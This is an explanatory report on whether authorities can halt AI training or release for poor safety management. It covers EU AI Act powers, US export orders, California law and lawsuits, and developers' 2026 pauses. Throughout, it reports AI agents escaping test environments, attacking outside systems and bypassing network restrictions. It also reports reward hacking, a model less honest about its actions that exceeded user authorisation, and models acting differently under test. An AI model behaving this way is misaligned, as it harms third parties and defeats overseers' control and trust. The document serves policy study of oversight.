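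A regulator that relies on companies' reports has good reason to be lenient when they report failings honestly and severe when they hide them. It still needs to be able to discover failings itself, through unannounced inspections or tips from employees, because a company with no risk of being caught gains nothing by coming forward.

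## What current law lets authorities stop at an AI developer

A company needs no licence to train or release an AI model in the European Union or the United States, so there is no licence for authorities to suspend in the way the FAA can suspend an airline's certificate. Authorities have some power over released models. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued an order that took two models offline for almost three weeks. Authorities have much less power over models that a company uses only internally, and hardly any over training.

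Their powers have two kinds of trigger. A dangerous-model trigger lets an authority act because of what a model can do or has done. A deficient-management trigger lets it act because the company does not find and control its risks properly, whether or not any of its models is dangerous. The developer in the earlier example released ten models in two years and cut short the tests on three of them. That pattern would be enough for a deficient-management trigger, whereas a dangerous-model trigger would require the authority to show that at least one of the models was dangerous.

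### Public release in the European Union

Only the European Commission enforces the rules in the EU's 2024 AI Act for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It does so through its AI Office, whose enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

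Article 55 applies to the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes these as risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate the risks its development, release or use may create, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

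The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. If they are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if it needs it, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Article 93 then allows it to ask for measures "where necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the text in force, lists three:

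- Compliance: the developer takes steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.
- Mitigation: the developer reduces a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- Restriction: the developer limits the model's availability on the market, withdraws it or recalls it.

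If the developer with the shortened tests sells its models in Europe, it has probably breached Article 55, but the compliance measure does not mention that article. The Commission could instead try Article 53, which requires technical documentation that includes the developer's test results. That would be a weak remedy, since the developer might satisfy it by honestly recording that it had cut the tests short.

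The Commission would have to evaluate a model before it could ask for mitigation. If the three models turned out to be harmless, the Commission would have no serious concern to base the request on, however bad the company's practices were.

Article 93 sets no specific condition for the restriction measure. Read literally, it lets the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate, and a missing test could be the reason. The developer would reply that this reading would make the strict condition on the mitigation measure pointless, because the Commission could avoid it by asking for something harsher. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why it did not just ask for the tests.

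Lawyers and politicians tend to describe restriction as a last resort. Christoph calls it the most extreme case, for non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and Wilson Sonsini reserves it for "serious cases". Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, speaks of recalling "dangerous models", according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). No court has ruled on the question. The developer's argument seems the stronger one after a first lapse, but it would weaken if the developer had ignored several requests to run the tests. Ignored findings similarly make it easier to close a chemical plant under Seveso.

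Even a successful request would apply to a model, not to the company. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using another. The developer could withdraw its three poorly tested models and then release an eleventh under the same pressure.

### What a European fine can do

A management failing can lead to a fine much more directly. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, including those in Article 55. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days' turnover. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Based on OpenAI's 2025 turnover, the German broadcaster ZDF put the company's maximum at slightly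 less than €400 million in ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to give information or for blocking an evaluation, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can prove the refusal without showing that a model is dangerous, much as an aviation regulator can prove that an airline failed to produce its safety records without showing that its flights are unsafe.

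By the earlier deterrence calculation, a 20% chance of a $600 million fine is an expected loss of $120 million. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so skipping tests could be profitable if an earlier release won it even three days' worth of sales from a competitor.

If a developer refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission's remedy is again a fine. The Commission can act more directly against applications that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, because the AI Office supervises these as products and can order an unsafe one off the market. That power depends mainly on the product being dangerous.

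Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal doesn't suspend the decision unless a judge orders a suspension, and a similar rule applies when a British chemical plant appeals against a prohibition notice.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's first steps

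The EU's rules on safety management are mostly in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary document from 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral have signed, but Meta has not.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice resembles the FAA's requirements for a safety management system. Signatories write a framework for assessing systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report on each model before release. They also give named people responsibility for risk, with enough money and staff, and promote a healthy risk culture. If a model's risks are not acceptable, they commit not to go ahead with its development, release or use without further safeguards. This is the only part of the European scheme that clearly covers a decision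 to stop training, and the developer makes that decision itself.

Breaking the Code is not an offence, but it would be evidence that the company had breached Article 55. If a developer offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter. A developer could promise, for example, never to release a model before its tests are complete. The ValuJet and Wells Fargo cases suggest that an authority can secure more changes to a company's management with the company's agreement than through its powers alone, although both companies agreed only after they had done serious harm.

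The AI Office prefers informal contact. The European Commission (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues are not enough. On 31 July, two days before those powers took effect, officials said they were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies' models had hacked other organisations, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

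The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent testing, and how developers monitor their models after release, which are largely management matters.

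Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had asked both companies about the incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that deficient safeguards could lead to the 3% fine.

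According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, an online software library. The failure to report is easy to prove, but the incident happened before the Commission could impose fines.

There is no sign of a withdrawal. ZDFheute reports that bans are possible in theory but not under discussion in Brussels, and that a full procedure usually takes months or years. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. Christoph says the unit supervising the most advanced models is small.

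### Public release in the United States

The strongest action against a released model so far came under export-control law, which has little to do with safety management. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

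The government was worried that the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks could be bypassed. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. After two weeks, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), neither side described the technical changes that led to the reversal.

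The order was quick and effective, but it came with no published conditions for restarting, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid a similar order. A dangerous model plainly triggered it. Export controls apply to a technology and who may have it, and bad management would matter only as a reason to think the technology might reach the wrong people.

Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of federal agencies. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. By contrast, an airline that the FAA grounds in an emergency can get a decision from an independent board within 60 days.

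The government can also influence a release without issuing an order. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but objected to the government choosing the customers.

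### Internal deployment

The AI Act's duties depend on a company placing something on the market, which is why lawyers call it product legislation. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. But a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

An explanatory passage in the Act's preamble makes the position less clear. It exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same passage, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could argue that the duties apply only once a model has reached the market, while the Commission could argue that the exemption was not meant for the most dangerous models. No court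 has considered either argument.

The June export order affected internal use because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Such an order might seriously disrupt a developer that relies on researchers from abroad, but it would not stop American staff from using the model, even if they managed it badly.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to report on them to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report, but the law gives no official the power to stop the internal use.

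### Training

The Commission's position on training is ambiguous. It told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. The two statements are compatible if the duties begin with training but the Commission enforces them only once the model reaches Europe, by release or by accident. In that case, nobody enforces the duties in time to prevent an accident.

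The official had in mind an accident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, left a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not released the models behind the agents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case has raised the question whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus.

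Even if the EU AI Act covers a model still in training, Article 93 hardly fits a training run, because nobody can withdraw or recall a model that is not on the market. The Commission's power to request mitigation measures is more promising, because the article does not limit what those measures may involve. Pandit suggests that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until the company has addressed its safety problems. A request to suspend training would go much further, and the Commission would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern about the model.

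No American statute lets an official order a company to stop training a model because it is dangerous or because the company is badly managed. Authorities would have to persuade a court. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were their own decisions.

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, contains the clearest provision in American AI law for penalizing deficient safety management. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to comply with its own framework.

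The developer that shortened its tests three times would have broken SB 53 even if all its models were harmless. If a court counted each release as one violation, the penalty would be at most $3 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 80 minutes. The law also gives developers an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, because they then have less to violate. The FAA, by contrast, sets the outcomes that every airline's SMS must achieve.

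SB 53 informs the state more than it restrains companies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies check the companies' claims. Some of the evidence gathered this way may later justify stricter rules.

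New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois, with SB 315, have followed California's model, as Ziosi notes. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agreed version that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. He ordered state agencies to speed up the implementation of both. Any deficiencies the assessors find could support a case under SB 53 or a lawsuit, but neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 lets authorities order a shutdown.

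### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisance. A public nuisance here is an activity that interferes with the public's safety or use of property, and a court can order the person responsible to end it.

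The complaint is largely about management. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It attributes these failures to a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had identified, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

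Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to ensure that it tests and develops its models safely. If he succeeds, the judge could set conditions for testing, which would make this the only current American case that might restrict how a developer trains its models. For example, an order could bar each test until OpenAI had working containment.

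California can point to real attacks on other organisations, and it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, so its lawsuit does not show that poor management alone is enough to sue a developer. A company with the same culture but no escapes or false promises would be much harder to sue. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that the claims rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, neither of which sets standards for safety management.

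The state also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, so the method of counting could matter as much here as in OSHA cases.

OpenAI could appeal an order. Under California law, an appeal generally suspends an order that requires a company to do something new, but not one that only forbids an action. A ban on testing without containment would therefore probably stay in force during an appeal, while an order to build a new monitoring system might not.

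### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used that power against management failings. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC alleged that it had not tested the system's accuracy, monitored its errors or trained staff properly.

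The Rite Aid case is probably the closest American precedent for stopping a company from using AI because it managed the risks badly. The precedent is limited because the system had already led staff to accuse innocent customers, and because the company settled. Rite Aid could also run its shops without facial recognition, whereas a frontier developer cannot operate without its models.

The FTC could also treat a broken safety promise as deception. A company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it may have misled its customers, as with the misstatements that California alleges. If the FTC issues an order after its own hearing, the company can appeal to a federal appeals court, but the order generally takes effect after 60 days unless the FTC or a court suspends it.

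| Power in force | What it could stop | Main trigger | During an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission request under Article 93 | Release in the EU | Dangerous model, though the text is wider | Stays in force unless a judge suspends it |
| Commission fine under Article 101 | Nothing | Either | Stays in force unless a judge suspends it |
| US export controls | Release, and use by foreign staff | Dangerous model | Normally stays in force |
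| Penalty under SB 53 | Nothing | Deficient management | Depends on the court |
| State suit for an injunction | Any stage, if a court agrees | Harm or deception, with management as evidence | Depends on the kind of order |
| FTC order | Any stage, if the practice is unfair or deceptive | Harm or deception, with management as evidence | Takes effect after 60 days unless suspended |

Authorities have two powers to take a model off the market without first suing the company, and both apply mainly to dangerous models. Of the laws covered here, only SB 53 deals with safety management alone, and it has the smallest sanction.

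### California's proposed shutdown orders

California currently has no emergency power to shut down AI models, and the legislature would have to create it. An expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended such powers in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to 16 November 2026. Newsom promoted the report two days later, but it is not binding.

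Under the proposal, officials could order a model stopped if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control over it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when companies refused to contain their systems themselves. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

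This power depends on the model being dangerous, a test close to the imminent danger that OSHA must show before a court will stop a plant. Poor management could count as evidence, since a company whose agents had escaped 80 times would struggle to claim that it was in control. But the order would end when the danger passed, even if the company had not fixed the cause. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the NRC kept the reactors shut until management changed.

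Other recommendations deal more directly with safety management. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent checks during training, development and deployment. Licensed assessors would send regulators their unredacted findings. Developers would have to show that they could shut their models down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. This would directly limit development, but the cap would depend on the kind of work, not on how well the company managed it.

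The assessors' independence would matter if their findings led to sanctions. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The report suggests the state consider assigning assessors itself. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

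A draft California ballot initiative went further on safety management, but it has not become law. The initiative, which the state's Attorney General summarised in February in *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), would have created a commission to regulate large AI companies. Companies would have had to submit safety plans and give notice before expanding their systems' capabilities. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could have issued, changed or revoked an annual certification of each plan, delayed some expansions and issued emergency orders. A revocable certificate for a safety plan is closer to the FAA's approach than any AI law now in force, although its strength would have depended on what a company could still do without one.

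### Federal proposals

In September 2026 the leading developers signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It deals with management more directly than any federal law on AI, but it is not binding.

Some members of Congress want binding rules. Reuters reports a proposal to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Because the rule requires only participation, a company with poor safety management could comply by taking part, while a company with a safe model could be fined for deploying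 it without doing so.

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and favours slowing AI development, thinks the new Congress may have large majorities for shutdown powers, but is not sure. He expects President Trump's opposition to binding rules to be the main obstacle. By his count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them voted for a bill, they would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

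## Whether a finding of deficient management should halt AI training or release

Most of the shutdown powers under discussion in the United States would apply to dangerous models. Legislators could also let an authority stop a developer because it manages safety badly, as the NRC stopped Peach Bottom, even if nobody had shown that any of its models was dangerous. The argument for doing so has five premises:

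1. Tests cannot show that a model is safe, so an authority also needs evidence that the developer is competent.
2. A finding of deficient management reliably shows that the developer is not competent.
3. The developer's work would carry a serious risk if it continued in the meantime.
4. A halt would lower that risk by more than it raised others.
5. No milder measure would be enough.

If only the last premise is false, an authority should still act on the finding, but with something less than a halt.

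Akash Wasil and colleagues defend the ideas behind this argument in *Affirmative safety* (2024). They would require developers of high-risk AI to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Developers would have to provide technical evidence and evidence about their organisation, such as its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies. They would bear the burden of proof, as companies applying for an airline certificate do. A badly managed developer might therefore fail to make its case even if its model looked harmless.

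Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, raise doubts about shutdown powers of any kind. They find it dangerously unclear who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Their doubts apply more strongly to a power triggered by deficient management, because "deficient" is vaguer than "out of control".

### What tests leave open

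A model that tries to break into other computer systems in 3 of every 1,000 tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without doing so. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have about a 90% chance of passing, and would then make about 100 attempts if staff and customers gave it a million tasks. Running more tests helps, but the tests also have to resemble real use, and the model has to behave the same way when it recognises a test. After Claude models attacked real systems in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misbehaviour.

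A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that an authority need not judge the developer's competence. Containment and monitoring limit what even a badly behaved model can do, and inspectors can check these safeguards directly.

But these safeguards depend on people. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. The monitoring worked, but the procedure for responding to it failed. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical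 capabilities* (2026) that its teams should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

Poor management can also make the model itself more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. Researchers trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks in which it could earn the reward by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave as badly.

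The experiment deliberately concentrated the flawed tasks, and Anthropic does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. But Anthropic admitted that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks, which then stayed in training for longer. A procedural failing such as careless reviewing could therefore plausibly produce a dangerous model, and later tests might miss the danger. This supports the first premise for the most capable models, but management matters much less for a small model that could do little damage.

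### What a finding shows about competence

In the earlier audit example, most of the operators flagged by a single audit were sound. Auditors of AI developers may be less accurate, because their standards are new and they have few past accidents to learn from. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an authority could examine each one for months and keep evaluators there permanently. Anthropic has started giving METR researchers access similar to an employee's.

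In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks who would set the criteria. He does not trust developers to grade their own work and thinks government agencies will struggle to hire enough experts. He also worries about private auditors paid by developers. Before the financial crisis, rating agencies took payment from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad securities. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

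These doubts matter little when an auditor reports that a required review does not exist. It is harder to tell why the review is missing, because the files look the same whether someone overlooked one form or the developer habitually skips reviews before launches.

A further objection is that safety procedures designed for factories do not suit research. Operators of a chemical plant know what its process is supposed to do, but researchers train a new model partly to discover what it can do. They therefore cannot list all its hazards beforehand, and an auditor might mistake sensible improvisation for bad management. OpenAI concedes part of this. In September 2026 it published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it will be hard to make these as rigorous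 as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI thinks developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan look for lessons about AI in the safety-critical industries where safety cases originated.

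Even though researchers can't predict everything that will happen in a training run, they can write down what they expect, what result would make them stop, and who has the authority to stop it. An auditor can reasonably find management deficient if they haven't. Unpredictability is a stronger objection to a finding that a team failed to foresee a new hazard, and such a finding should count for less in AI research than in a chemical plant.

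Good documents do not prove competence either. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run that went wrong in September, but it wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. An auditor who only checked that the document existed would have passed it. Auditing a company against its own rules has a similar weakness, because the rules may not cover the risky activity. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally, so an auditor who applied it strictly might find nothing missing for a model still in training.

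### The risk of carrying on

How serious a risk must be to justify a halt depends on what the halt would cost. Suppose postponing a large training run costs a developer $5 million a day, so a 60-day delay costs $300 million. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the delay must lower the chance of one by 0.3 percentage points to pay for itself. Nobody can measure the effect of a missing risk review that precisely. Whether people favour a halt on weak evidence will therefore depend on how likely they consider an accident that could kill millions. Lorica thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is fairly low, but even he finds short delays to complete safety testing reasonable.

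The risk also depends on the stage of the work. A release exposes the public, whereas a training run with no internet access exposes far fewer people. The Hugging Face attack showed that a developer can wrongly believe it has cut off internet access.

Opponents of a halt can point out that the developer's earlier models would stay in use, so stopping the next one would not remove the existing risk and could even prolong it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. If an authority had frozen OpenAI's releases before Astra came out, customers would have gone on using the model that did worse on this test.

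A newer model can behave worse than the one before it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more often exceeded what users had authorised. An authority considering a freeze should therefore compare the new model with the one it would replace, and allow safety fixes whatever the result.

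### How developers paused in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work in 2026, so there is evidence about how a halt works in practice.

| Pause | What the company stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month | Testing and repair of those environments |
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products |
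| OpenAI, same period | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | As above |
| Anthropic, after its July test incidents | External cyber evaluations, some internal ones, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for RL, longer for some environments | Lower-risk RL |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | End date unclear | Work on less capable models |

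In each case the company decided for itself when to resume.

Anthropic's April freeze is the closest example of a halt for deficient management, because it came before the July incidents and concerned a failing process. The company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required staff to re-certify every environment they had fixed before it could enter another run. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair.

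OpenAI's summer pause began as an emergency measure immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. On 18 August it announced that it had paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back the largest run. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but held back some smaller experiments.

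The next incident came 23 days later, when the agent reached the public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run for good and then paused the rest of its work on its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause also covered evaluation and use with tools. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had its own testers attack the system again. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described the pause in the past tense on 1 December but gave no end date.

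Anthropic's summer pauses followed its report of 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An outside testing company had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. Anthropic told reporters that it paused some training environments to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review by staff and others needed a better monitoring tool.

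These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop particular kinds of work for weeks while keeping its products running, then restart in stages. Stopping a training run is also less physically dangerous than stopping a refinery, because the developer can save a copy of the model and resume from it later. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after its model began to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier copy.

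They are weaker evidence that an authority could impose a halt. The companies knew which work was dangerous and chose what to stop, but an authority would have to learn this from staff who might prefer to continue. The September incident is a reason to doubt restart decisions that a developer makes alone. OpenAI had set new requirements, judged that it met them, and had another escape within a month.

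Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she described pacing as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. A remedial sanction works the same way. The article warned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time.

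OpenAI has since made its internal rules stricter. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the September guidelines, that someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and that any of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. If staff find a problem that undermines a safety case, they must be ready to pause all the affected runs. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

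OpenAI has therefore accepted that a missing document can be enough to stop a training run, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. There is still disagreement about whether someone outside the company should be able to enforce the rule. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers should prove their safeguards before crossing set capability thresholds, but they left open how anyone would enforce this and what governments should do.

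### Rivals, safety work and abuse of power

Halting a deficient developer could still make matters worse overall. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. This was not unusual, as all three developers' policies compared in an early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had conditions for halting. Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them.

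This argument is stronger against a careful developer pausing on its own than against an authority halting a careless one. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident over the next six months, and a pause would lower that to 0.3%. If a rival rushes to take advantage and its own risk rises from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk goes up by 0.3 percentage points. If the halted developer is instead badly managed, with a 2% chance of an accident that a halt would lower to 0.5%, the same reaction from the rival leaves the total risk one percentage point lower. The halt would raise the total risk only if the rival's risk rose above 2.5%.

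Such a jump is possible if the rival is outside the authority's reach or is managed even worse. The authority would therefore need to know something about how the other developers it oversees operate, and it would have to apply the same standard to all of them. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage. Developers that are ahead can also wait more easily. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which had a strong position after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, should hold back its next top models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

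A halt can also stop safety research. Anthropic's summer pauses interrupted the cyber evaluations that measure how dangerous its models are, and OpenAI's September pause included evaluations too. Researchers have to run a model to find out why it misbehaves. In August, OpenAI addressed this by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. An authority could similarly exempt safety work that runs in isolation. Developers would have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research, so an independent party would have to check the exemptions.

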